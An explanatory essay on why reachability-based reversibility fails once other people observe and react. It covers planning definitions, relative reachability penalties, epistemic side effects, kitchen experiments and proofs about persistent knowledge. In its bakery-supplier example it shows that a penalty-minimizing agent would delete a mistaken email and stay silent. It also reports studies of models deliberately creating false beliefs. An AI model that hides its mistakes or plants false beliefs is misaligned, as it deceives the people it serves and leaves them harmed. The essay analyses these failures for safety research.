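# Why reachability-based reversibility breaks down when other people observe and react

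## Reversibility as the ability to return to an earlier state

In research on artificial agents, an action is reversible if the agent can afterward return to the state it acted from. Sliding a chair across a room is reversible because the agent can slide it back, but smashing a plate is not. The distinction matters for safety because designers cannot write perfect instructions, so agents will make mistakes, and a mistake does far less harm when the agent can undo it.

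Automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal, gave an exact definition of reversibility as the ability to return to an earlier state. Research on side effects, the changes an agent causes incidentally while doing its job, turned that definition into a number that a designer can subtract from the agent's reward. Both fields began with an agent alone in its world. Agents built on language models now send emails and place orders, and the people who receive them remember what they read and act on it. It is therefore harder to determine whether an agent can return to the state before it sent an email than whether it can slide a chair back.

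That definition already guides proposals for such agents. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) suggest treating an action as low-stakes if the agent can certainly reverse it at a small cost, and having the agent ask a human otherwise. In their example, a shopping agent may put an item in the cart freely because removing it takes one step. But once the agent has placed the order and the item has shipped, undoing the purchase requires a return, which costs ten times as much as any other step.

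### States, actions, transitions and policies

The usual teaching example is a gridworld, a flat grid of cells like a chessboard. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of them, built at the AI company DeepMind to test agents for unsafe behaviour. The agent occupies one cell and can move one cell left, right, up or down. If a wall is in the way, it stays put.

The grid also contains a vase, a box, and a goal cell on the far side. If the agent walks into the vase, the vase breaks permanently. If it walks into the box, the box slides one cell in the same direction, as long as that cell is empty. The agent can push but not pull, so it can move a box in the middle of the floor in any direction but can never get one out of a corner, because it would have to stand where the walls are.

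A state is a full description of the world at one moment, as far as the model includes it. Here it consists of the agent's cell, the box's cell, and whether the vase is whole, so a room of twenty cells has at most 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states. The state leaves out the colour of the walls and the time of day, so no two states differ in them. Planners represent a state as a value for each variable. An action has a precondition, which is the values that certain variables must have before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the new values that certain variables have afterwards. All other variables keep their old values.

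A transition is the step from one state to the next when the agent acts. In a deterministic world, the state $s$ and the action $a$ fix the next state, written $T(s,a)$. If chance is involved, they fix only the probabilities of the possible next states. Either way, what happened before $s$ makes no difference, so two agents that reach the same state by different routes face the same future. Researchers call such a model, with a reward for each step, a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "walk right until there is a wall, then walk up".

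Reachability is whether, or how quickly, some sequence of the agent's actions can lead from one state to another. It can hold in one direction but not the other. For example, an agent can break a vase in a few steps, but no sequence of actions can make the vase whole again.

### Reversible and uniformly reversible actions

In planning theory, an action $a$ is reversible in a state $s$ if some finite sequence of actions leads from the result back to $s$. Written out, there must be actions $a_1, \ldots, a_k$ such that

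$$T(\ldots T(T(s,a),a_1)\ldots,a_k)=s.$$

The sequence may be long and need not contain anything like an opposite of $a$, but it must end in $s$ itself, with every variable at its old value. This matters for planning because if the agent could reach its goal from $s$, it can still do so after a reversible action by first going back to $s$. Reversible actions therefore never lead into a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach.

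An agent usually needs to know whether an action is reversible in more than one state. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) defines an action as reversible over a set of states if, for every state in the set where the agent can take the action, some sequence of actions leads back to that state. The sequence may differ from state to state. The paper also defines a stricter notion, uniform reversibility, which requires a single sequence, called the reverse plan, to work for all of those states. The agent can then undo the action without working out which of the states it started from.

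*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) illustrates this with a delivery truck on one-way roads. The truck drives from A to B. No road leads straight back, but one road runs from B to C and another from C to A, so "drive to C, drive to A" is a reverse plan, and it works wherever the packages are. If a truck may enter a location only when that location is free, the same plan fails whenever something occupies C. Driving from A to B is then still uniformly reversible over the states in which C is free, but no longer over all the states in which the truck can make that drive.

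The truck is an instance of a general result. Chrpa and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a single reverse plan works from every state in which the agent can take the action if and only if some reverse plan involves only variables mentioned in the action's precondition. If a plan depends on or changes any other variable, the agent could have taken the action with that variable at either of two values, because the precondition doesn't constrain it. For one of those values, either a step of the plan is impossible or the plan leaves the variable at the wrong value.

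Many ordinary actions meet that standard, including loading a package, moving a toy block and turning part of a Rubik's cube. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, July 2026) extended the definitions to action templates, so that one check can establish that unloading undoes loading for any truck, package and place. Without uniformity, deciding in general whether an action is reversible is as hard as planning itself, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. When an action has several possible outcomes, planners distinguish weak reversal, which may succeed, from strong reversal, which the agent can guarantee.

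### From a yes-or-no test to a penalty

The exact definition is very strict. In the box world of Leike and colleagues, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner. On a path two steps longer, it pushes the box to the right, onto open floor. After the longer path, the agent can still push the box back to where it stood, but doing so leaves the agent on the far side of the box, unable to return to its own starting cell. The starting state is therefore out of reach in both cases, a difficulty that *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) also notes. The yes-or-no test counts both pushes as irreversible, though anyone would prefer the second. Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to keep the option of moving the box back.

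Telling the two pushes apart takes a measure of how much the agent has cut off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, supplied one. They compare the present state $s_t$ with a baseline, which in the simplest version is the starting state $s_0$ (they also tried the state the world would have reached without the agent). For every possible state $x$, they work out how much harder $x$ is to reach now than from the baseline. The average of these losses is the relative reachability penalty:

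$$d(s_t; s_0) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s_0;x) - R(s_t;x),\ 0\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of all states, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $R(s;x)$ is the reachability of $x$ from $s$, a number between 0 and 1. Krakovna and colleagues wrote the penalty as a plain sum. Dividing by the number of states changes only the scale and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Taking the maximum with zero discards gains in reachability, so an agent cannot offset one lost state by making another easier to reach.

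$R$ has two versions. In the undiscounted version, $R(s;x)$ is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting from $s$ to $x$. In a deterministic world, this is 1 if a path exists and 0 if none does. The discounted version also accounts for time. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can reach in a minimum of $N$ steps has reachability $\gamma^N$, and a state it can never reach has reachability 0. (If outcomes are random, $R$ is the highest expected value of $\gamma^N$.) The undiscounted penalty applies only to irreversible changes, whereas the discounted version also slightly penalizes changes that take time to reverse.

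A world of four states is enough to compute it. Leave out the agent's position, and let the vase be whole or broken and the box stand left or right. One action slides the box to the other side, and works in both directions. Another breaks the vase. The starting state A has a whole vase and the box on the left. Sliding the box leads to B, breaking the vase leads to C, and doing both leads to D. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reachabilities and losses are these:

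| Target state | From A (start) | From B | Loss in B | From C | Loss in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vase whole, box left | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: vase whole, box right | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C: vase broken, box left | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| D: vase broken, box right | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average loss | | | 0.0475 | | 0.475 |

The penalty for breaking the vase is ten times the penalty for sliding the box. Without discounting, sliding the box has a penalty of 0 because the agent can reach all four states from B, while breaking the vase has a penalty of 0.5 because the agent can reach only two of them from C.

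Averaging over all states also means that a second accident increases the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues consider two vases, which again gives four states. Breaking one vase makes two of the states unreachable, for an undiscounted penalty of 0.5, and breaking the other makes a third unreachable, which raises the penalty to 0.75. If the penalty depended only on whether the agent could still reach the starting state, it would be at its maximum after the first vase broke, and the agent would have no further reason to spare the second.

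The designer subtracts the penalty, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, from the agent's reward at each step. The agent can still take irreversible actions that the task needs if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. A strict ban on making the starting state unreachable would prevent the agent from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, however much the user wanted one. Later researchers kept the penalty but changed what it measures. Attainable utility preservation, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as a generalisation of relative reachability, penalises an agent for substantially changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals.

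### The original gridworld tests

In the box world, an agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. Leike and colleagues also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts a further 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The short path earns 45 points and a hidden score of 35. The detour earns 43 on both. Leike and colleagues trained two learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect the reward without regard to where the box went, since the box's final position did not affect their reward.

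Krakovna and colleagues then gave a simple learning agent the relative reachability penalty in the same world. The agent took the detour, with a hidden score of 43, for every weight $\beta$ between 0.05 and 2. Two other penalties failed at every weight. One depended on how easily the agent could return to the exact starting state. It reached its maximum as soon as the box moved in any direction, so pushing the box into the corner added no further penalty. The other counted differences in position between the present state and the baseline, and it was the same for a push into the corner as for a push onto open floor.

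Another test put a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt, with a person waiting at the end to eat it. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the starting state is unreachable once somebody has eaten the sushi. When the baseline was what would have happened without the agent, it mostly left the dish alone. These tests were proofs of concept on tiny grids. Krakovna and colleagues computed the penalties with full knowledge of the environment and acknowledged that the idealised measure is not tractable in environments much more complex than these.

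The box world is still in use. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) described the grid to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, without mentioning what was unsafe. When they could learn only from the reward, both typically took the short path, which gave a hidden score of 35. When each dangerous step also triggered a bare warning, both learned the detour from the warnings, without computing reachability.

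### What the definition assumes

Russell and Norvig (2010) write in *Artificial Intelligence* that classical planning covers "fully observable, deterministic, static environments with single agents". Relative reachability doesn't require determinism, since it also works with probabilities. But treating a return to an earlier state as undoing an action still relies on four assumptions.

1. The state description is complete: everything that matters about the world is among its variables. This excludes effects on anything the model leaves out, for which the agent pays no penalty and which no reverse plan has to restore. Designers often leave things out deliberately. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of language-model agents that revise their work partway through, omits elapsed time and tokens (the pieces of text that such a model processes) from the agent's state, on the ground that they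 play no role in decisions about what to roll back. The vase-and-box world has no variable for what a bystander saw.

2. Only the agent changes things on purpose. The world may still contain machinery and chance, because fixed transition probabilities can describe a conveyor belt or a gust of wind. The assumption excludes other parties with aims of their own, who watch what the agent does and choose a response. With the starting state as baseline, the restriction is tighter. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, methods that protect the way back to the start suit worlds in which the agent is the only source of change.

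3. The agent sees the whole state. In the formal model of Leike and colleagues the agent observes the current state at every step, so it knows where it has to return to and can tell when it has arrived. This excludes partial observability, the condition of an agent that sees only part of the state and must infer the rest. A uniform reverse plan eases the demand somewhat, because the agent need not know which of the relevant states it acted from. It does have to know that the state was one of them.

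4. Returning to a state restores everything that matters. An agent that pushes the box away and later puts everything back ends up with the same penalty, zero, as an agent that never touched the box. This excludes any importance that attaches to the route: that the box was gone for an hour, say, or that somebody needed it in the meantime. A modeller could write the route into the state as a running log of events, which would make the description more complete. But such a log only ever grows, so no sequence of actions would lead back to an earlier state, and every action would count as irreversible.

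## How an agent's actions change what other people know and believe

An agent that breaks a vase in front of somebody changes what that person knows as well as the vase. An epistemic effect is a change that an action makes to what someone knows or believes. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith brought the idea into research on side effects in *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023). They count an epistemic effect as a side effect if the agent's objective doesn't explicitly ask for it. Designers can easily overlook such effects because the usual reward functions depend only on the state of the environment, not on what anyone believes about it.

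In a talk called *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) argued that an agent's side effects on what people know and believe may be more dangerous than its physical side effects. People can see a broken vase and respond to it, but they can't inspect another person's beliefs.

### False beliefs, ignorance and unwelcome true beliefs

Klassen and colleagues sort epistemic effects by the condition in which they leave the other person.

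An agent can create a false belief by saying something untrue, by doing something that leads onlookers to the wrong conclusion, or by changing the world while nobody is watching. For example, if nobody sees someone eat the cake from the fridge, a housemate will still expect to have it after dinner.

Ignorance means that a person no longer knows something they knew before. If someone changes an account's password without telling its owner, the owner no longer knows how to log in. If a robot moves tools to unfamiliar places, the person who needs them no longer knows where they are.

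True beliefs can be unwelcome too. Klassen and colleagues imagine Bob, who believes that the mall is closed but that it would be safe to go there if it were open. Both beliefs are false, because the mall is open and there is a pandemic. Bob's virtual assistant corrects only the first belief, so he goes to the mall, still thinking it is safe, and gets infected. A true belief can also be unwelcome simply because the information was private, as when someone finds out about their own surprise party.

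Klassen and colleagues require knowledge to be true, so an action can change what people know without changing what they believe. The housemate knew the cake was in the fridge while it was there. Once it was gone, they still believed it was there but no longer knew it, because the belief had become false.

Unseen changes like this are easier to reverse. If the agent only moved the cake to a neighbour's fridge, it can bring the cake back before anyone looks, and the housemate's belief is true again. Once the housemate has opened the fridge and found no cake, bringing it back doesn't restore the old situation, because they know it was gone.

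### Messages, and actions that people merely see

An action that people merely see has no addressee or definite content, unlike a message, and it doesn't leave a stored copy that somebody can delete, as a message usually does. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a person who sees someone grab the car keys and infers that they are going out with the car. Whoever took the keys may not know that anyone was watching. The inference also depends on what the onlooker already knows, since someone who knows that the car is being repaired will draw a different one. Hanging the keys up again puts them back where they were, but it gives the onlooker another action to interpret, perhaps as a change of mind.

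Some actions change only what people know. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that visibly tries to open a door it knows is locked. The human watching learns that the door is locked, but the physical state stays the same, so an agent that tracks only physical states has nothing to reverse.

People can also learn from what an assistant leaves out. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a human asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and the assistant hides the versions that are incompatible with the human's other software. By itself, the shortened list contains less information than the full one, but a human who knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions can tell that every listed version will work. How much people learn from an action therefore depends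 on what they know about the agent's policy, so a designer can't work it out from the action alone.

Language models can already change what others believe through actions alone. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by having them run simulated places such as a hotel and a hospital. The models could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but they couldn't talk to anyone. For example, a model can make a character falsely believe that a clock is in the cupboard by letting the character see it there, sending the character out and then moving the clock.

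GPT-5, the best of the six models, succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and outperformed the human participants. False beliefs were harder to produce than true ones for both models and humans, because a false belief also requires controlling what the character doesn't see. The characters did only what the model directed, so the experiment tests the creation of beliefs but not how people act on them.

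High scores on tests of reasoning about other minds also call for some caution. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that exploiting accidental patterns in such tests can yield up to 99% accuracy, and that questions about beliefs are especially prone to these shortcuts. Slater and colleagues don't rule out shortcuts in their own results.

### A mistaken email to a supplier

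Suppose that a bakery has a standing order for flour and uses an AI agent for its purchasing. By mistake, the agent emails the supplier to cancel the order. The supplier reads the email and sells the flour it had set aside to another customer. Three variables are enough to model this:

- Mailbox: "empty", or "message" if the cancellation is in the supplier's mailbox.
- Belief: "stands" if the supplier takes it for granted that the bakery wants its flour, "cancelled" if it believes that the bakery doesn't, and "corrected" if it knows that the bakery cancelled by mistake and still wants the flour.
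- Stock: "held" if the supplier still has the flour, and "resold" if it doesn't.

| Step | Who takes it | Possible when | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | Agent | Mailbox is empty | Mailbox: empty → message |
| Read | Supplier | Mailbox has the message, belief is "stands" | Belief: stands → cancelled |
| Resell | Supplier | Belief is "cancelled", stock is held | Stock: held → resold |
| Delete | Agent | Mailbox has the message | Mailbox: message → empty |
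| Correct | Agent, by phone | Belief is "cancelled" | Belief: cancelled → corrected |

If the agent notices its mistake late, events run like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(\text{empty, stands, held}) &\xrightarrow{\text{send}} (\text{message, stands, held})\\
&\xrightarrow{\text{read}} (\text{message, cancelled, held})\\
&\xrightarrow{\text{resell}} (\text{message, cancelled, resold})\\
&\xrightarrow{\text{delete}} (\text{empty, cancelled, resold})\\
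&\xrightarrow{\text{correct}} (\text{empty, corrected, resold})
\end{aligned}
$$

No step leads from "corrected" back to "stands", because a supplier that has heard the correction still remembers the cancellation. This model assumes that the memory persists, but this can be proved under stated conditions in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. There is also no step from "resold" back to "held", because the flour now belongs to someone else.

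Microsoft's recall function can delete a delivered email from recipients' mailboxes, by default even if they have already read it, according to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*. It does not delete copies that a recipient forwarded by hand. Recall used to work only within one organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that from August 2026 it would also work on mailboxes in other organisations that have listed the sender's organisation as trusted. A bakery's agent may therefore be able to remove an email it sent from a supplier's mailbox. But Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) warns that even after a successful recall, the recipient may already have read or acted on the message.

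Suppose a designer uses relative reachability, the penalty for making states harder to reach, and models only the mailbox. The model then has two states, and the agent can move between them by sending or deleting the email, so sending it counts as reversible. Without discounting, the penalty is always zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 0.05 while the email is in the mailbox and returns to zero when the agent deletes it. The penalty is the same whether or not the supplier read the email before the agent deleted it.

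With all three variables in the model, the email is reversible until the supplier reads it, after which no sequence of steps leads back to the start. The table below gives the undiscounted penalties. A state counts as reachable if any sequence of steps by the agent or the supplier leads to it. Ten states are reachable from the start, and the penalty is the fraction of those ten that are no longer reachable.

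| Situation | Penalty, mailbox only | States still reachable | Penalty, all three variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent, not yet read | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Read, then deleted | 0 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Read, deleted, corrected before any resale | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Read, resold, then deleted | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Read, resold, deleted, then corrected | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

The extra variables make the irreversibility visible, but the penalties are a poor guide to what the agent should do next. Once the supplier has read the email and the agent has deleted it, the penalty is 0.2 if the agent keeps quiet and 0.8 if it phones, whether or not the call comes in time to save the flour. A call in time is penalized this heavily because it rules out every future in which the supplier resells the flour, and relative reachability counts those lost states like any others. An agent that only minimized the penalty would delete the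 email and say nothing, since the penalty for silence is only 0.6 even after the resale.

A designer could avoid the calculation by treating delivery itself as irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies deliberately delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the stored message. That rule is stricter than the three-variable model, in which the agent can still take back an unread email.

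### Adding the human's prospects to the robot's reward

Klassen and colleagues started instead from how well the other person will be able to do after the agent has finished. In their set-up, a robot acts first, and a human then acts in the resulting world. Each has its own reward function. The robot sees the whole state, but the human sees only part of it. The robot gets its ordinary reward at every step and, at the end, an additional reward proportional to the reward the human can expect to collect from then on.

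In an earlier version of the method, the human saw everything, so that expectation was a function $V(s)$ of the state alone. No such function is well defined for a human with a partial view, because her actions depend on what she has observed. If she watched the robot move the dishes, she goes straight to their new place, but if she was out of the room, she looks in the old cupboard first. The state is the same in both cases, but she needs more steps in the second.

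Klassen and colleagues therefore used a history-state value function, $V(h,s)$. This is the total reward that the human can expect if the world is in state $s$ and she has the history $h$ of observations and actions behind her. The history determines what she will do, and the state determines what will happen when she does it. The robot's augmented reward is then

$$
r'(s_0,a_0,\ldots,s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) =
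\begin{cases}
\alpha_1\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) & \text{if } s_{t+1} \text{ is not terminal}\\
\alpha_1\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, \mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\big[V(h,s_{t+1})\big] & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $r$ is the robot's original reward, and a terminal state is one in which its task ends. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the robot's own task and the human's prospects count, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The robot doesn't know exactly what the human wants or how she will go about it, so it averages over possible value functions using a probability distribution $P$.

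The history $h$ consists of what the human observed while the robot worked. The robot can therefore receive different rewards for two routes to the same final state if the human saw different things along the way.

This formula also rewards the robot for leaving the human better off than before. A designer who wants only to prevent harm can cap the expected value at a baseline, its level in the starting state.

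### The kitchen experiments

Klassen and colleagues tried this in a small simulated kitchen with an oven, a fridge and two cupboards, one in the corner and one on the right. The robot has to cook a meal and leave, and then the human comes in. She can't see into closed cupboards or observe the robot's actions. Whoever takes an action loses one point. The robot learned its policy by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, with $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 4.01$. At those weights, the robot benefits from taking an extra step if it spares the human a loss of more than about a quarter of a point.

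They compared three robots: one with only its original reward, one with the augmented reward, and one with the augmented reward calculated as if the human could see everything.

In experiments A, B and C, the cooking utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand cupboard. The robot needs both for cooking and may put them away in either cupboard. The human wants either the utensils or the dishes, and the robot considers the two equally likely. She looks first in the cupboard where the item used to be. In A she wants the dishes, and in B the utensils. In C she wants the dishes again, but the robot doesn't know that she gives up after one cupboard.

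The robot with the augmented reward put everything back where it came from, which lost it four points. The robot with the original reward put everything in the corner cupboard, which was faster. The robot that assumed the human was all-seeing put everything in the right cupboard, because someone who knew where things were would need fewer steps to reach them there.

In experiment D, the floor is wet. The human can't see that, but a "Wet Floor" sign stands in the middle of the kitchen. If the robot walks over the sign, the sign falls, and the human wrongly believes that the floor is dry, slips and loses ten points. The robot loses two points if it goes around the sign.

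In experiment E, the human only needs to go to the fridge, but there is expired food in the right cupboard. If the robot leaves that cupboard open, she sees the food but not that it has expired. She loses three points to extra steps and five more by getting sick. Her belief that there is food in the cupboard is true, but it harms her for the same reason the truth about the mall harmed Bob. The robot can prevent this by taking one step to close the door.

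The table gives the change in the human's reward that resulted from each robot's behaviour:

| Robot's reward | A: wants dishes | B: wants utensils | C: wants dishes, looks once | D: wet floor | E: expired food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original only | −7 | 0 | −∞ | −10 | −8 |
| Augmented, assuming the human sees everything | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −8 |

An entry of −∞ means that the human couldn't complete her task.

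The robot that assumed an all-seeing human gave weight to her interests but still harmed her in B, D and E. In B, it chose the cupboard that would have been most convenient if she had known about the change. She didn't know, so she went to the corner cupboard first. In D, as Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith explain in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, an earlier version of the paper, the imagined human doesn't need a sign to see that the floor is wet. Knocking the sign over therefore seemed harmless. In E, an all-seeing human would have known about the food, and that it had expired, whether the door was open or closed, so closing the door seemed a wasted step.

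Its perfect scores in A and C were luck. It put everything in the right cupboard, which happened to be where the dishes belonged.

### Limits of the method and later work

These were preliminary experiments in one small kitchen, with scenarios chosen to illustrate the method. Klassen and colleagues also wrote the human's possible policies by hand, so the robot did not have to learn how people behave. They suggest that future systems could infer people's goals from their behaviour. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) makes some progress in this direction with a system that infers what people believe, without labelled examples of beliefs, and uses the result to predict their actions. When the researchers altered an inferred belief, the predicted action changed systematically. An agent would need predictions of this kind to foresee that a supplier who believes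 an order is cancelled will resell the stock.

The kitchen method also represents beliefs only implicitly, through the human's expected reward, so the robot has no reason to avoid creating a false belief that doesn't lower that reward. A human whose goal is to find something out is also hard to model. *BeliefNest* (2025), a simulator that works with the video game Minecraft, fills part of this gap by representing each character's beliefs, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In the model of Emmons and colleagues, the human assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, given everything she has observed.

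Other follow-up work dealt only with physical effects. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restated the earlier method for AI agents, with values that depend only on the state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined a side-effect penalty with a way for the agent to take another's perspective. The agent smashes a vat to free a person trapped inside and otherwise tries to avoid breaking vats. None of the scenarios depends on what the trapped person believes.

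For reversibility, the most serious restriction is that the human acts only after the robot has finished. Once the robot has left the kitchen, it can't correct anything, whereas the bakery's agent can still phone the supplier after the supplier has read the email. Emmons and colleagues let the human and the assistant act repeatedly and influence what the other observes, but they study when an assistant should withhold information, not whether it can take information back. The human in the kitchen example also learns nothing until she comes in. Until then, the robot can undo any change to what she will learn by restoring the kitchen, just as it could with the cake.

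The augmented reward also measures harm to the other person, which does not always coincide with irreversibility. In experiment A, the human lost seven points because dishes were in the wrong cupboard, although the robot could have carried them back at any time before it left. In the supplier example, a supplier that resells the flour at a higher price is better off. If the reward includes only the supplier's prospects, the agent receives no penalty for the email, although the flour is gone and the bakery has none. Including the bakery's prospects would account for its loss, but the size of that loss would not indicate whether the agent could still get the flour back.

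## Why a retraction cannot return someone to not having known

A retraction is a later message that withdraws or corrects an earlier one. It may well persuade the recipient to stop believing the earlier message, but it can't return them to the state they were in before they heard it. In the supplier example this was an assumption. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The recipient's memory is part of the state.
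2. Memory accumulates, so the recipient never forgets unaided.
3. The sender can add to the recipient's memory but can't remove anything from it.

Once the message arrives, the recipient's memory contains it, and neither the recipient nor the sender will remove it. Since memory is part of the state, no sequence of the sender's actions leads back to the earlier state. By planning theory's definition, sending the message was irreversible, however well the retraction worked.

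### Whether the premises hold

In a Markov decision process, the current state and action must determine the probabilities of what happens next. A supplier that remembers a mistaken cancellation may ask for confirmation of the next one, while a supplier that never received it may not. The state must therefore include the recipient's memory whenever it affects what the recipient does. A modeller who leaves that memory out can count sending an email as reversible, but the model will not distinguish between these two suppliers.

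An action can still be reversible when the comparison includes people's memories, because people remember only what they learned of. For example, moving the housemate's cake and bringing it back unseen is reversible. A running log of events would make every action irreversible, and so would the agent's own memory, because the agent remembers everything it did. The agent's memory therefore has to stay out of the comparison.

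A sender can't remove people's memories of an email, even if somebody deletes it. But if an administrator restores a program from a backup made before a message arrived, the program does return to its earlier state.

The claim that memory accumulates is the most doubtful. Logicians call this property perfect recall. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* explains that an agent with perfect recall never forgets having ruled out a possible course of events. *Knowing How to Plan* (2021) gives a version for single actions, in which an agent that can't tell two states apart after an action couldn't tell them apart before. It notes that most work on epistemic planning, in which agents plan with what they and others know, implicitly assumes this property.

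*Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators* (2010) distinguishes two meanings of not losing information. In the first, an agent can use differences in what it knew earlier to tell present situations apart. In the second, the histories the agent considers possible must stay consistent over time. The two meanings are equivalent in S5, the standard logic of knowledge, but not outside it.

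Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call accumulating knowledge an idealization because it generally requires unlimited memory. A machine with ten bits of memory has only 1,024 internal states, so some different histories must leave it in the same state, and that state doesn't determine which of them occurred. Similarly, if a recipient keeps only its latest ten messages, the sender can push out a mistaken one by sending ten more. If those repeat the ten that the recipient held before the mistake, its memory returns to exactly what it was.

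But Fagin and colleagues also point out that limited memory is enough for a limited interaction if it can hold the whole history. When a robot learns a telephone number, designers don't usually worry that it will forget the number a few steps later. A mistaken email and its retraction make a very short history, so the premise is most plausible when the retraction soon follows the mistake.

### A proof that knowledge of a message persists

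*How processes learn* (Chandy and Misra, 1985) gives a model in which the argument can be proved. The model describes systems of separate programs, called processes, that communicate only by messages and cannot see one another's states. In each event, a process sends a message, receives one, or takes an internal step. A computation is a finite sequence of events across the whole system in which every message is sent before it is received. All messages are distinct, so if a process sends the same text twice, the two copies carry different sequence numbers.

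For a computation $x$, write $x_p$ for the events that happened at process $p$, in order. If $x_p = y_p$, then $p$ can't tell $x$ from $y$, because it went through exactly the same events in both. Knowledge is truth in every computation that the process can't tell apart from the actual one:

$$(p \text{ knows } b) \text{ at } x \iff b \text{ is true at every computation } y \text{ with } y_p = x_p.$$

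Whatever a process knows is therefore true, since the actual computation is one of those it can't rule out.

These definitions are enough to prove that a process that has received a message $m$ knows ever after that somebody sent it:

1. Let $z$ be any computation in which $p$ has received $m$, however long ago. Then the receipt of $m$ is among the events in $z_p$.
2. Let $y$ be any computation that $p$ can't tell from $z$. Since $y_p = z_p$, the receipt of $m$ is in $y$ too.
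3. Every receipt comes after a sending, so in $y$ somebody sent $m$.
4. This is true of every such $y$, so at $z$ process $p$ knows that somebody sent $m$.

A retraction is one more event in $z$, and the proof holds whatever else $z$ contains. Before anyone sent $m$, the process couldn't know that someone had sent it, because no one had, and no continuation leads back to that condition.

The proof is about knowing that somebody sent the message $m$, which is different from knowing its content. If the message was false, the recipient never knew its content, because nobody can know something false. If processes send $m$ only when some fact about the past is true, such as that friends have booked a room for a surprise party, the recipient permanently knows that fact too. Disclosing a true secret therefore adds more permanent knowledge than making a false statement.

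### How a process can lose knowledge

Facts about the past can't change, but other facts can, and a process can stop knowing them. Chandy and Misra call a fact local to a group of processes if the group always knows whether it is true. Only events at those processes can change such a fact. They prove a lemma that if a fact is local to the group of all processes other than $p$, receiving a message can't make $p$ lose knowledge of it, sending a message can't make $p$ gain knowledge of it, and an internal event at $p$ can't do either.

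When $p$ receives a message, it can rule out every computation in which nobody sent that message, so there are fewer possibilities for what the others have done. When $p$ sends a message, the number of possibilities grows, because the others may have received it and reacted. A retraction is another message the recipient receives, so it can't remove anything the recipient knows about facts under other people's control, including any secret of the sender's that the original message revealed.

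One of their examples is a row of five processes that pass a single token back and forth. While the middle process holds the token, it knows that the process at the left end doesn't. It loses this knowledge when it sends a message passing the token to its left-hand neighbour, because the neighbour might then pass the token on to the end.

Their theorem on how knowledge is lost extends this to what processes know about one another. If $p$ knows that $q$ knows something, and later $q$ doesn't know it, then a message must have travelled from $p$ to $q$ in between, directly or through other processes. For example, suppose a shopkeeper has promised a customer to stay open until the customer calls. The customer knows that the shopkeeper knows the shop is open, and the shopkeeper can lose that knowledge only after the call. The call leads to this loss only because the shop then closes, so it is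 no longer true that the shop is open.

The shopkeeper still knows that the shop was open earlier. In this model, any process that loses knowledge of a fact still knows that the fact was true at the earlier point, because the process's later history begins with its earlier one.

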